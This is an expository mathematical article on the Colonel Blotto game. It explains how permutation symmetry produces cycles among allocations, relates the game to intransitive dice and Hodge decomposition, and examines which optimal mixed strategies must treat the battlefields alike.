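# Why the Colonel Blotto game is highly non-transitive: permutation symmetry and the size of optimal mixed strategies

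## The Colonel Blotto game and the idea of non-transitivity

In the Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a budget of units, such as troops, among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever puts more units on a battlefield wins it. The French mathematician Émile Borel proposed the game in 1921, and it has become a standard model of rivals dividing limited resources among several contests. Jayanti (2021), in *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces*, lists elections, advertising, research and development, and species competing for habitats among its uses.

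Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind compared games that people play, such as tic-tac-toe, Go and StarCraft II, with games that theorists invented for study. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), they found that the number of distinct styles that counter one another shrinks towards the top level of skill in the games people play, but keeps growing in Blotto. They briefly explained this by the fact that Blotto's fields are interchangeable. The explanation sounds plausible, but judging it requires some exact definitions.

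### Rules, payoff and the number of allocations

Let N be the number of units each player has, K the number of fields, and m = N/K the average number of units per field. An allocation is a list of K whole numbers, none negative, that add up to N. When allocation x meets allocation y, the payoff to x is the number of fields x wins minus the number it loses:

payoff(x, y) = sign(x₁ − y₁) + sign(x₂ − y₂) + … + sign(x_K − y_K)

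where sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a tie. Some authors scale this differently. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, divides the sum by K, which changes neither who wins nor which strategies are best.

Czarnecki and colleagues set N = 10 and K = 5, and the examples from here on do the same. The allocation (3,3,2,2,0) wins two fields against (2,2,2,2,2), ties two and loses one, for a payoff of +1. Against the same opponent, (6,1,1,1,1) wins one field and loses four, for a payoff of −3. Its six units on the first field achieve no more than three would. Because the margin of a win doesn't matter, good play consists largely of winning fields narrowly and losing them by a lot.

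An allocation can be written as a row of N stars, one per unit, with K − 1 bars separating the fields. The number of allocations is therefore the number of ways to choose places for the bars, C(N+K−1, K−1). This is C(7,2) = 21 for N = 5 and K = 3, and C(14,4) = 1,001 for the running example. Order matters, so (4,3,2,1,0) and (0,1,2,3,4) are different allocations, and the same five numbers can appear in 120 different orders.

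### Mixed strategies and the value of the game

An allocation is a pure strategy, meaning that a player who adopts it does the same thing every time. In the running example, an opponent who knows a player's pure strategy can always beat it. The opponent can copy the allocation, then move the units from its fullest field to the other four, one to each. The fullest field holds at least two units, because the average is two. If it holds four or more, the opponent wins the other four fields and scores +3. If it holds three, the opponent wins three fields, ties one and loses one, for +2. If it holds only two, the allocation must be (2,2,2,2,2), and (3,3,2,2,0) scores +1 against it. Jayanti makes the same point about budgets that players can divide as finely as they like, where a tiny amount of extra force on each remaining field is enough.

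So a careful player randomises. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, and its support is the set of allocations with positive probability. The dispute over Blotto is about the size of the support.

With the allocations numbered from 1 to 1,001, let A be the table whose entry a_ij is the payoff of allocation i against allocation j. The game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) and symmetric (both players have the same allocations to choose from), so swapping the two allocations flips the sign of the payoff: a_ij = −a_ji. If one player draws from mixed strategy p and the other from q, the first player's average payoff is pᵀAq, the sum of p_i a_ij q_j over all pairs (i, j).

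John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the founding result of the field, covers every finite zero-sum game with two players. As Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, present it, there is a number V, the value of the game, such that

max over p of min over q of pᵀAq = V = min over q of max over p of pᵀAq.

One player has a mixed strategy that secures an average payoff of at least V whatever the opponent does, and the other has one that concedes at most V on average. These strategies are called optimal. Karlin and Peres also prove that a pair of strategies is optimal exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

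In Blotto with equal budgets, V is 0. Let p be a strategy that guarantees at least V against every strategy, including itself, so that pᵀAp ≥ V. Swapping the players flips the sign of the payoff but leaves the match-up of p against p unchanged, so pᵀAp = −pᵀAp = 0, and therefore V ≤ 0. The same argument for the other player gives V ≥ 0.

This makes optimality a finite check, because a mixed strategy p is optimal if its average payoff against each of the 1,001 allocations is at least 0. Mixed opponents need no separate check, because p's payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of its payoffs against single allocations. If q is another optimal strategy, every allocation in the support of q scores exactly 0 against p, because none can score above 0 and their weighted average must be 0. An optimal player cannot lose on average, but may well win less against a weak opponent than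 a player who exploits that opponent's habits.

### Transitive and non-transitive games

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from a to b and from b to c, it also holds from a to c. "Taller than" is transitive. "Beats" need not be, and the standard example is rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
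| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A game is non-transitive when some of its strategies form a cycle, which Czarnecki and colleagues define as a chain in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. When a game has such a cycle, no ranking of its strategies from strongest to weakest can predict every result.

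Because the value of the game is 0, an optimal strategy can't give the opponent a positive average payoff from any throw. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The opponent's average payoff is s − p from playing rock, r − s from paper and p − r from scissors. These add up to 0, so if none is positive, all are 0. The only optimal strategy is therefore r = p = s = 1/3, and its support contains all three throws.

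In games at the other extreme, a single number captures each player's strength. The Elo system, originally designed for chess, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between ratings. Czarnecki and colleagues used this principle to build an artificial "Elo game" as a purely transitive comparison, in which the chance that player i defeats player j is 1/(1 + e^(−(S_i − S_j)/400)), where S_i and S_j are their ratings. The player with the higher rating always has the better chance, so there can be no cycle in which each player is favoured over the next.

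An Elo rating assumes more than transitivity. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) explains that it assumes log-odds add up, so the log-odds of i beating j plus those of j beating k must equal those of i beating k. If Ann beats Bob 60% of the time and Bob beats Carol 60% of the time, Elo predicts that Ann beats Carol about 69% of the time. If the true figure were 95%, the three players would still be transitively ordered, but Elo's predictions would be wrong.

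A published rating list is therefore weak evidence that a game is transitive. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the ratings have a unique fixed point even when the assumptions behind the Elo system fail, and that this point depends on how often each pair of players meets. For example, if one player always throws rock, another always throws paper and a third always throws scissors, and all pairs meet equally often, each player wins half of their games. All three then have the same rating at the fixed point, so the system predicts an even chance in matches whose result is certain.

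In Blotto, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, different allocations often draw. In the running example, (3,3,2,2,0) beats (2,2,2,2,2), which beats (4,4,1,1,0), but the first and last draw. "Beats" is therefore not transitive in the strict sense, even though these three allocations don't form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game monotonic when "beats" is strictly transitive, but whether a ranking exists depends only on whether there are cycles.

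A finite symmetric game in which no pure strategy is optimal must contain cycles. Without cycles, a walk that starts at any strategy and keeps moving to one that beats the current one never returns to an earlier strategy. It must therefore stop, and it can only stop at a strategy that no other beats. That strategy never scores below 0, so it is optimal on its own. The game with N = 10 and K = 5 must contain cycles, since each of its 1,001 allocations loses to some other.

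The converse fails, because a game can have many cycles among middling strategies and still have one best way to play. Czarnecki and colleagues describe the games people enjoy in roughly this way. They found Blotto unusual because it still has cycles among its strongest strategies, not merely because it has cycles.

### From Borel to Hart

Borel's 1921 note came before von Neumann's 1928 theorem, so Borel posed the problem without any assurance that games of this kind have a solution. According to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024), the note dealt with both whole units and continuously divisible ones. The divisible version was solved first, in 1938, when Borel and Jean Ville found a solution for three fields and equal budgets.

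Gross and Wagner's *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (1950), a RAND Corporation research memorandum, describes Colonel Blotto and an enemy attacking a set of hills. It solves the game for two hills with any budgets, for three hills of unequal value with equal budgets, and for any larger number of equally valuable hills with equal budgets. For three equal hills, it gives several different optimal strategies. In one, Blotto picks a random point on the surface of a hemisphere. Others use a hexagon and a family of increasingly fine "snowflakes". Brian Roberson completed the divisible case in 2006 by solving the games with unequal budgets.

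The game is harder to solve with whole units, because every allocation must consist of integers that add up to the budget. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, found optimal strategies for every game with equal budgets, including the running example. Dziubiński recently solved some cases with unequal budgets, but others remain open.

Finding one optimal strategy is easier than finding all of them. For whole units, there is still no general description of all optimal strategies. When K divides N, as with N = 10 and K = 5, Dziubiński has described every possible marginal distribution of optimal play, meaning the probabilities of placing 0, 1, 2 and so on units on a given field. Many different mixtures over allocations can share the same marginals but have supports of different sizes.

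### The 2020 explanation

Czarnecki and colleagues measured non-transitivity by the number of strategies in an equilibrium, first of the whole game and then, repeatedly, of what remains after removing the strategies already counted. They report that these groups get larger as play gets stronger in Blotto, with N = 10 and K = 5 and in the other settings they tried. Their explanation, in an appendix, has three steps:

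1. The game is permutation invariant. Rearranging the fields in the same way for both players leaves the payoff unchanged.
2. This "forces optimal strategy to be played uniformly over all possible permutations": a player who uses (4,3,2,1,0) must use all 120 of its rearrangements equally often.
3. The support of the equilibrium therefore grows.

They write that real-world games, by contrast, are almost always ordered and sequential, which they offer as the reason these games narrow at the top. In the main text, they also conclude that such even mixing is difficult for a human player to achieve.

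The game has permutation symmetry because rearranging the fields in the same way for both players only changes the order in which the payoff formula adds its terms. This differs from the symmetry between the players, which makes the value of the game 0 and which rock-paper-scissors also has. The word "forces" is doubtful because it makes the second step a claim about every optimal strategy, and the game can have a great many of them.

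It is also not obvious how this symmetry could make the strong groups larger than the weak ones, since the fields are just as interchangeable for a weak player as for a strong one. And sequence might affect a game's shape for reasons unrelated to permutations. The following sections test each step, starting with the cycles.

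## How allocations beat one another in cycles

A player can beat a known allocation by copying it and moving just two units, as long as there are at least three fields and one of them holds two or more units. The player takes two units from that field and adds one to each of two other fields. The new allocation loses one field, wins two and ties the rest, for a payoff of +1. In the running example, with N = 10 and K = 5, this turns (2,2,2,2,2) into (0,3,3,2,2).

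An allocation that never loses must therefore have at most one unit on every field, which requires N ≤ K. Conversely, if N ≤ K, an allocation x with one unit on each of N fields never loses. Suppose an opponent wins a of those fields, ties b and leaves c empty, and also wins d fields on which x has nothing. Then x has a + b + c units, while the opponent has at least 2a + b + d. Both totals are N, so c ≥ a + d, and the opponent loses at least as many fields as it wins.

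With only two fields, every match is a draw, because a unit more on one field means a unit less on the other.

Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022) write in *Principal Trade-off Analysis* that every allocation has a counter unless K = N or K ≤ 2. The exception should also cover N < K. For example, (1,1,0) never loses when N = 2 and K = 3.

Making the two-unit move three times, from a different field each time, leads back to the start because the changes to the three fields, (−2,+1,+1), (+1,−2,+1) and (+1,+1,−2), add up to zero. For example, (2,2,2,2,2) becomes (0,3,3,2,2), then (1,1,4,2,2), then (2,2,2,2,2) again, and each allocation beats the one before it by +1. The three moves are possible whenever one field has at least two units and another has at least one, so every Blotto game with N ≥ 3 and K ≥ 3 has cycles. Even when N = K = 3, where (1,1,1) never loses, (2,1,0), (0,2,1) and (1,0,2)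 form a cycle. When N > K ≥ 3, the only allocations on no cycle are those with all their units on one field, such as (10,0,0,0,0), which beat nothing.

Cycles can also link quite different ways of playing. With N = 10 and K = 3, the size that Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, used for their Blotto experiments, one cycle runs as follows:

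| Winner | Loser | Result on each field | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5,5,0) | (4,3,3) | win, win, loss | +1 |
| (6,2,2) | (5,5,0) | win, loss, win | +1 |
| (4,3,3) | (6,2,2) | loss, win, win | +1 |

Spreading evenly loses to concentrating on two fields, which loses to concentrating on one field and putting a little on the others, which loses to spreading evenly. Strang and colleagues found the same pattern with 75 units and three fields, where (38,37,0) beats (25,25,25), (70,0,5) beats (38,37,0), and (25,25,25) beats (70,0,5). They broke the table of results down into "disc games", continuous versions of rock-paper-scissors in which each strategy is a point in a plane and the advantage goes to whichever of two strategies lies clockwise of the other. Although the game has 2,926 allocations, three disc games reproduced about 80% of its structure. One captured the cycle between the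 different ways of playing, and the other two captured cycles among rearrangements of the same three numbers, such as (50,25,0), (0,50,25) and (25,0,50).

### Cycles among rearrangements

Permutation symmetry produces these cycles directly. Let g be a rearrangement of the fields and gx the allocation that results from applying it to x. If gx beats x, then x lies on a cycle:

1. Rearranging the fields for both players leaves the payoff unchanged, so payoff(g²x, gx) = payoff(gx, x) > 0, and the same holds at every later step.
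2. Applying g often enough, say r times, brings every field back to its original place, so gʳx = x.
3. In the chain x, gx, g²x, …, each allocation therefore beats the one before it, and the chain returns to x after r steps.

For example, let g move every number one field to the right and the last number to the front. It turns (6,3,1) into (1,6,3), which loses the first field to (6,3,1) but wins the other two. Applying g again gives (3,1,6), which beats (1,6,3). Applying it a third time gives back (6,3,1), which beats (3,1,6).

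Swapping the numbers on just two fields of x always gives an allocation that ties with x. If the two numbers differ, the new allocation wins one of those fields and loses the other. The tie also follows from the lemma, since swapping twice restores x, and two allocations can't each beat the other.

An allocation loses to one of its own rearrangements exactly when it contains at least three different numbers. If three fields hold a > b > c, the rearrangement that puts c, a and b in those fields loses the first and wins the other two. If the allocation contains only two different numbers, any rearrangement replaces the smaller with the larger exactly as often as the reverse, so the result is a tie. In the running example, only 21 of the 1,001 allocations contain fewer than three different numbers: (2,2,2,2,2) and the rearrangements of (6,1,1,1,1), (5,5,0,0,0) and (10,0,0,0,0). The other 980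 all lie on cycles of their own rearrangements.

Moving every number in (4,3,2,1,0) one field to the right gives (0,4,3,2,1), which loses one field to the original and wins four. Its payoff of +3 is the largest possible in this game, because two different allocations with the same total always win at least one field each. Repeating the shift gives a cycle of five allocations. Each beats the one before it by +3 and the one before that by +1, so each beats two of the others and loses to two, as in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, a five-way version of rock-paper-scissors. Each of the 120 rearrangements of (4,3,2,1,0) beats 37 of the others, loses to 37 and draws with 45.

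A longer cycle doesn't always contain a cycle of three. It always does in a tournament, which is a set of players in which every pair has a winner (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, 2026). Blotto has draws, so this can fail. With N = 6 and K = 4, the four cyclic shifts of (3,2,1,0) form a cycle, but allocations two steps apart draw, so no three of them form a cycle.

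### Average payoff and strength

One way to measure the strength of an allocation is its average payoff against all 1,001 allocations. Since the payoff is a sum over fields, it's enough to work out what h units are worth on a single field. Of the 1,001 allocations, C(13−h, 3) put exactly h units on a given field, because the remaining 10 − h units can go anywhere on the other four. The net score of h is the number of allocations with fewer than h units on that field, minus the number with more:

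| Units h on the field | Allocations with exactly h there | Net score of h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 286 | −715 |
| 1 | 220 | −209 |
| 2 | 165 | +176 |
| 3 | 120 | +461 |
| 4 | 84 | +665 |
| 5 | 56 | +805 |

For example, two units on a battlefield win against the 286 + 220 = 506 allocations that place none or one there and lose to the 330 that place three or more, for a net score of 176. The average payoff of (2,2,2,2,2) across all 1,001 allocations is 5 × 176 / 1,001 = 0.88. The average for (3,3,2,2,0) is lower, at (461 + 461 + 176 + 176 − 715) / 1,001 = 0.56, yet it beats (2,2,2,2,2) by two battlefields to one.

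No allocation has a higher average net score than (2,2,2,2,2). Each additional unit on a field adds less to the total net score than the one before (506 for the first, 385 for the second, 285 for the third), so moving a unit to a field with at least two fewer units always raises the total. Against the whole list, (2,2,2,2,2) wins 640 times, draws 281 times (once against itself) and loses 80 times, to the rearrangements of (3,3,2,2,0), (3,3,3,1,0) and (4,3,3,0,0).

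All rearrangements of an allocation have the same average payoff, because rearranging the fields in the same way for both sides leaves the payoff unchanged and only reorders the list of 1,001 opponents. All 120 rearrangements of (4,3,2,1,0) average 0.38, although many of them beat others in the group. Any rating based on results against the full list is therefore the same for all 120.

The lemma about rearrangements also applies to weak allocations. For example, (9,1,0,0,0) averages −1.36 and lies on a cycle with (0,9,1,0,0) and (1,0,9,0,0). The number of rearrangements depends on how often numbers repeat, not on strength. The allocation (9,1,0,0,0) has 20, while (2,2,2,2,2), which has the highest average, has only one. Symmetry is therefore a good reason to expect cycles in Blotto, but it doesn't by itself explain the widening towards the top that Czarnecki and colleagues found.

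### Splitting a game into a transitive and a cyclic part

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, used a result from combinatorial Hodge theory to separate strength from cycles. If r_i is the average payoff of strategy i against all strategies, the payoff of i against j is

a_ij = (r_i − r_j) + c_ij

The difference r_i − r_j is the transitive part, which a rating list could predict. The cyclic part c_ij is whatever remains. The cycle through (2,2,2,2,2) splits like this:

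| Pairing | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,3,3,2,2) against (2,2,2,2,2) | +1 | −0.32 | +1.32 |
| (1,1,4,2,2) against (0,3,3,2,2) | +1 | +0.04 | +0.96 |
| (2,2,2,2,2) against (1,1,4,2,2) | +1 | +0.28 | +0.72 |
| Sum | +3 | 0 | +3 |

The transitive part of each payoff is the difference between two allocations' ratings, so these parts add up to zero around any closed loop. In a cycle where each allocation beats the next, the payoffs add up to more than zero, and the whole sum comes from the cyclic parts. Two rearrangements of the same allocation have equal ratings, so the payoff between them is entirely cyclic.

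*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* explains that the split is unique and the two parts are orthogonal. For m strategies, the possible payoff tables form a space of m(m−1)/2 dimensions, and the cyclic tables have (m−1)(m−2)/2 of them. With 1,001 allocations, that gives 1,000 dimensions for ratings and 499,500 for cycles. Because the parts are orthogonal, the sum of squared payoffs over all pairs equals the sum of squares of the transitive part plus that of the cyclic part. In the running example, the transitive part contributes about 35% and the cyclic part about 65%. These shares depend on which strategies the table includes, and this table counts all 1,001 allocations equally, even those no serious player would choose, such as (10,0,0,0,0).

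Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues extended the split in 2019 to games with infinitely many strategies, such as all the settings of a neural network. They call a game transitive if every payoff is a difference of two ratings, and cyclic if every strategy has an average payoff of 0. As with Elo ratings, a game without cycles may still not be transitive in this sense, because the payoffs must also add up. Suppose Ann always beats Bob and Carol, and Bob always beats Carol, with a payoff of +1 for each win. There is no cycle, but the average payoffs, which serve as ratings, are 2/3, 0 and −2/3 (counting 0 for a match against oneself). The difference between Ann's and Carol's ratings is 4/3, but Ann's payoff against Carol is 1, so the cyclic part for that match is −1/3.

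A large cyclic part therefore doesn't prove that a game has a cycle. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proves a similar point about m-Elo, the extended rating system that the 2018 paper built on the split. Even when a game has no cycles, m-Elo's transitive component can rank players in a different order from the game itself. This can happen because "beats" depends only on the sign of a payoff, and one part of a payoff can have a different sign from the whole. In Blotto, the two-unit move proves the cycles directly, without the split.

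The cyclic part can still improve predictions. In the 2018 paper, one version of the Go program AlphaGo won 70% of its games against a second version. The second version won all its games against another program, Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the first version. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and adding a single cyclic component corrected both without changing the third.

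### Intransitive dice

Dice with unusual numbers can also beat one another in cycles, and mathematicians have worked out how often this happens when the dice are random. Die A beats die B if A is more likely to roll the higher number than the lower one. In the 1960s the statistician Bradley Efron designed four six-sided dice in which each die beats the next, and the last beats the first, with probability 2/3.

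In Blotto, each number meets only the opponent's number on the same field, whereas on dice every face can meet every face. The two games coincide when a Blotto player shuffles an allocation at random over the fields before playing it. Each of the player's numbers then meets each of the opponent's with probability 1/K, so the average payoff is

(1/K) × the sum of sign(x_i − y_j) over all pairs of fields i and j

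*The Emergence of League and Sub-League Structure in the Population Lotto Game* (Artiglio, Youkhana and Nishimura, 2022) describes this equivalence between Blotto with indistinguishable fields and a game of designing dice. All rearrangements of an allocation become the same die, so cycles among them disappear, but other cycles remain. For example, after shuffling, (5,5,0) still beats (4,3,3) by an average of 1, (4,3,3) beats (6,2,2) by 1, and (6,2,2) beats (5,5,0) by 1/3.

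Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013), in *Intransitive Dice*, studied dice with n sides whose numbers lie between 1 and n and add up to n(n+1)/2, the total of a standard die. They treated every such set of numbers as equally likely, ignoring the order of the faces. The 32 six-sided dice of this kind form 4,960 triples. In 2,333 of these triples no two dice tie, and 577 of those, about 25%, form a cycle. In samples of larger dice, ties became rarer and the share of cycles among all triples rose, reaching 24.5% with 50 sides. They conjectured that this share tends to 1/4 as the number of sides grows.

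Their five-sided dice match the running example. Subtracting 1 from every face gives the 12 sets of numbers that make up allocations of 10 units over five fields with at most four units on any field. Of the 220 ways to choose three of these sets, 23 form a cycle, 54 form a transitive order, and the rest include a tie. In one cycle, (2,2,2,2,2) loses on average to (3,3,3,1,0), which loses on average to (4,4,1,1,0), which loses on average to (2,2,2,2,2).

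In a large tournament, at most about 1/4 of all triples of players can form cycles. Any triple that doesn't form a cycle has exactly one player who beats the other two. A player with w wins beats both others in w(w−1)/2 triples, and the total over all players is smallest when everyone wins equally often. As Chatterjee and Bhattacharya explain, the share of cycles is then at its maximum, which tends to 1/4 as the number of players grows.

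Polymath, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, proved the 1/4 result for a slightly different model in *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (2022). In this model every ordered sequence of faces is equally likely, as if drawing allocations rather than sets of numbers. The proof first shows that a 1/4 share of cycles is equivalent to nearly every die beating about half of the others. It then fixes a die A and writes its result against a random die B as a sum with one small term for each face of B. This sum is distributed almost symmetrically around zero, even with the total of B's faces fixed, so B beats A about half the time. Sah and Sawhney also proved the result for the original model in *The intransitive dice kernel* (2023), and showed that the chance of a tie between two dice shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The share is close to 1/4 even for very small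 dice. For three-sided dice in a balanced model with uniformly distributed faces, *Exact probabilities for three and four dice in the balanced uniform model* (2023) gives the exact probability of a cycle as 307/1280, or about 0.24.

Conrey and colleagues had also conjectured that, for any fixed number of dice, every pattern of wins and losses becomes equally likely, as if a coin toss decided each pair. Cornacchia and Hązła (2020), in *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom*, disproved this for four dice. With coin tosses, four dice would have no cycles with probability 3/8, but they proved that the probability stays strictly above 3/8 for dice with faces drawn from all numbers between 0 and 1. Sah and Sawhney then calculated the limiting probability of every pattern for the two models with whole numbers. They found that results between large dice behave like the outcomes of a fixed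 rule rather than coin tosses.

The 1/4 result depends heavily on how the dice are chosen. Conrey and colleagues also tried dice with the same total but no upper limit on the faces, which correspond to Blotto allocations with no limit on units per field. Only 13 of 1,000 random triples of these 20-sided dice formed a cycle, compared with about 23% when no face could exceed 20. In Blotto, this limit is 2m units per field, twice the average. Cornacchia and Hązła report a proof that explains the difference. If the faces come from a continuous distribution that isn't uniform, three random dice with the same total almost never form a cycle, because some dice are stronger than others and the stronger die usually wins. With uniform faces, each extra point on a face is worth the same, so dice with equal totals are equally strong.

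The table of net scores shows the same effect in Blotto. Against all 1,001 allocations, each extra unit on a field is worth less than the one before, so allocations differ in strength. Those with no more than four units on any field have average net scores between 0.08 and 0.88, while the rest range from −1.86 to 0.35. Excluding the rest removes much of the difference in strength, and the dice results suggest that cycles then become far more common, even between players who shuffle their fields.

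## What permutation symmetry implies for optimal play

A player who shuffles an allocation over the fields before every game gives the opponent no particular arrangement to prepare for. It is a theorem that shuffling an optimal strategy gives another optimal strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues go further and treat shuffling as necessary for being unexploitable, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

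### The averaging theorem

For a mixed strategy p and a rearrangement g of the fields, let gp be the strategy that plays gx whenever p would play x. Suppose p chooses between (6,3,1) and (4,3,3) with equal probability, and g moves the last number to the first field and the others one field to the right. Then gp chooses between (1,6,3) and (3,4,3) with equal probability. By the theorem, if p is optimal, so is the average of all K! rearranged copies of p.

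1. Each copy is optimal. Rearranging the fields for both players leaves the payoff unchanged, so gp scores the same against an allocation y as p scores against g⁻¹y, where g⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes g. Since p averages at least 0 against every allocation, so does gp.
2. Any mixture of optimal strategies is optimal. A player who follows p with probability t and q with probability 1 − t scores, against any y, t times the score of p plus 1 − t times the score of q. If neither score is negative, the total isn't either. In mathematical terms, the optimal strategies form a convex set.
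3. The average of the K! copies, written σ(p), is one such mixture, so it is optimal.
4. σ(p) treats all rearrangements alike. Rearranging it once more only changes the order in which the K! copies enter the average, so x and gx always have the same probability.

The minimax theorem guarantees an optimal strategy p, so every Blotto game has an optimal strategy that gives all rearrangements of an allocation the same probability. A player can easily follow this strategy by drawing an allocation from p and randomly shuffling its numbers across the fields.

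The proof does not depend on exactly how Blotto counts points. *Efficient Method for Finding Optimal Strategies in Chopstick Auctions with Uniform Objects Values* (Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński, 2024) proves a closely related result for every zero-sum rule that depends only on how many fields each side wins, including rules that reward only winning a majority of fields.

Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game, zero-sum or not and with any number of players, has an equilibrium that all of the game's symmetries leave unchanged. A symmetry here is a permutation of the pure strategies that keeps each player's strategies together and preserves the payoffs, possibly with the players swapped. Blotto therefore has an equilibrium in which both players use the same mixed strategy and treat all fields alike.

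Averaging isn't enough to prove the general theorem, because outside zero-sum games the equilibria need not form a convex set. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each driver 0 if both swerve and −10 if both drive on. Otherwise, the driver who goes on gets +1 and the one who swerves gets −1. There are two asymmetric equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other drives on. Averaging them has both drivers swerving half the time, which isn't an equilibrium, because swerving then pays −0.5 on average and driving on pays −4.5, so each driver would rather always swerve. In the symmetric equilibrium, both swerve with probability 0.9.

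Nash used a fixed-point argument instead. His rule adjusts each player's mixed strategy by moving probability towards the pure strategies that earn more than the player's current average payoff, and the equilibria are exactly the combinations of strategies that the rule leaves unchanged. Since the rule refers only to payoffs, it keeps symmetric strategies symmetric. Brouwer's theorem, which says that a continuous map of a solid, ball-like set into itself leaves some point unchanged, then gives an equilibrium among the symmetric strategies.

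### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine which allocations to permute. For example, playing (10,0,0,0,0) and its four rearrangements with probability 1/5 each is symmetric, but it always loses to (2,2,2,2,2), four fields to one.

Nor does it say that every optimal strategy is symmetric. With N = 6 and K = 4, a player can choose between (3,2,1,0) and (1,0,3,2) by tossing a coin, and ignore the other 22 rearrangements. This is optimal:

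- On the first and third fields, the player has 3 units or 1, equally often. Against h units, that averages (2 − h)/2 for h up to 4, and more than (2 − h)/2 beyond that, because losing a field never costs more than 1.
- On the second and fourth fields, the player has 2 units or 0. By the same reasoning, that averages at least (1 − h)/2.
- The opponent's four numbers add up to 6, so the total is at least (2 + 1 + 2 + 1 − 6)/2 = 0.

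A player who always chose (3,2,1,0) would lose to (0,3,2,1) by three fields to one, so some randomness is necessary. It is optimal to choose with equal probability among (3,2,1,0), (0,3,2,1), (1,0,3,2) and (2,1,0,3), because an opponent who gains against some of these allocations loses at least as much against the others. The averaging theorem turns this strategy into an even mixture of all 24 rearrangements, which is also optimal, as is every blend of the two mixtures. In the running example, one optimal mixture uses only three of the 1,001 allocations.

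If a game has only one optimal strategy p, then p must give equal probability to any two pure strategies that a symmetry of the game maps to each other. For every symmetry g, the permuted strategy gp is also optimal, so it must equal p. For example, rock-paper-scissors has only one optimal strategy, and the game is unchanged when rock is replaced by paper, paper by scissors and scissors by rock, so optimal play gives each move probability 1/3.

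A game can have more than one optimal strategy even when all its pure strategies are equivalent under symmetry. Tewolde and colleagues describe versions of rock-paper-scissors in which the throws are arranged in a circle, and each beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with any others. With five throws, the even mixture is the only optimal strategy. With four, choosing between two opposite throws with equal probability is also optimal, since each of the remaining throws beats one of them and loses to the other. The four cyclic shifts of (3,2,1,0) form such a four-throw game, with (1,0,3,2) opposite (3,2,1,0).

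An opponent also can't exploit an uneven optimal player by rearranging an allocation. Suppose some optimal strategy q uses the allocation x. Then gq is also optimal and uses gx. Any allocation that an optimal strategy uses scores exactly 0 against every optimal strategy, so gx scores 0 against both the coin-tosser and someone who shuffles. Mixing evenly may be hard for people, but in the running example three allocations and a die are enough.

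### Types of allocation and the Colonel Lotto game

Call two allocations the same type if one is a rearrangement of the other. An allocation of K different numbers has K! rearrangements. When numbers repeat, swapping equal ones changes nothing, so the count is K! divided by the factorial of the number of times each value occurs. For (3,3,2,2,0) this is 5!/(2! × 2! × 1!) = 120/4 = 30. In the running example, the 1,001 allocations fall into 30 types:

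| Pattern | Example | Rearrangements of each | Types | Allocations in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five equal | (2,2,2,2,2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four equal | (6,1,1,1,1) | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Three equal, other two equal | (5,5,0,0,0) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Three equal, other two different | (9,1,0,0,0) | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Two pairs | (3,3,2,2,0) | 30 | 8 | 240 |
| One pair | (5,2,2,1,0) | 60 | 7 | 420 |
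| All different | (4,3,2,1,0) | 120 | 1 | 120 |

Only one type has five different numbers, because 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 is already 10.

A symmetric strategy is determined by the probabilities it gives to the 30 types. Hart used this to replace Blotto with a smaller game, Colonel Lotto, in which each player chooses an unordered list of numbers and the numbers in the two lists are paired at random. The payoff of list x against list y is the average over all pairings. If payoffs are measured as fields won minus fields lost, this average equals the sum over pairs that links Blotto to dice, divided by K. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* describes Colonel Lotto as Blotto between players who may use only symmetric strategies.

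The reduction works because one player's shuffling is enough: a shuffled x already earns the Lotto payoff against a fixed y, and shuffling y as well would change nothing. Two facts follow, which Dziubiński credits to Hart. Blotto and Lotto have the same value. And shuffling turns the optimal strategies of Lotto into exactly those optimal strategies of Blotto that are symmetric:

- If a mixture of types averages at least 0 against each of the 30 types in Lotto, its shuffled version averages at least 0 against each of the 1,001 allocations in Blotto.
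- Conversely, if a symmetric strategy is optimal in Blotto, its probabilities for the 30 types average at least 0 against every type in Lotto.

Checking whether a symmetric strategy is optimal therefore takes 30 comparisons instead of 1,001, and the reduction grows quickly with the size of the game. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński mention a game with 20 fields and 25 units, in which more than 10¹² allocations fall into 1,946 types.

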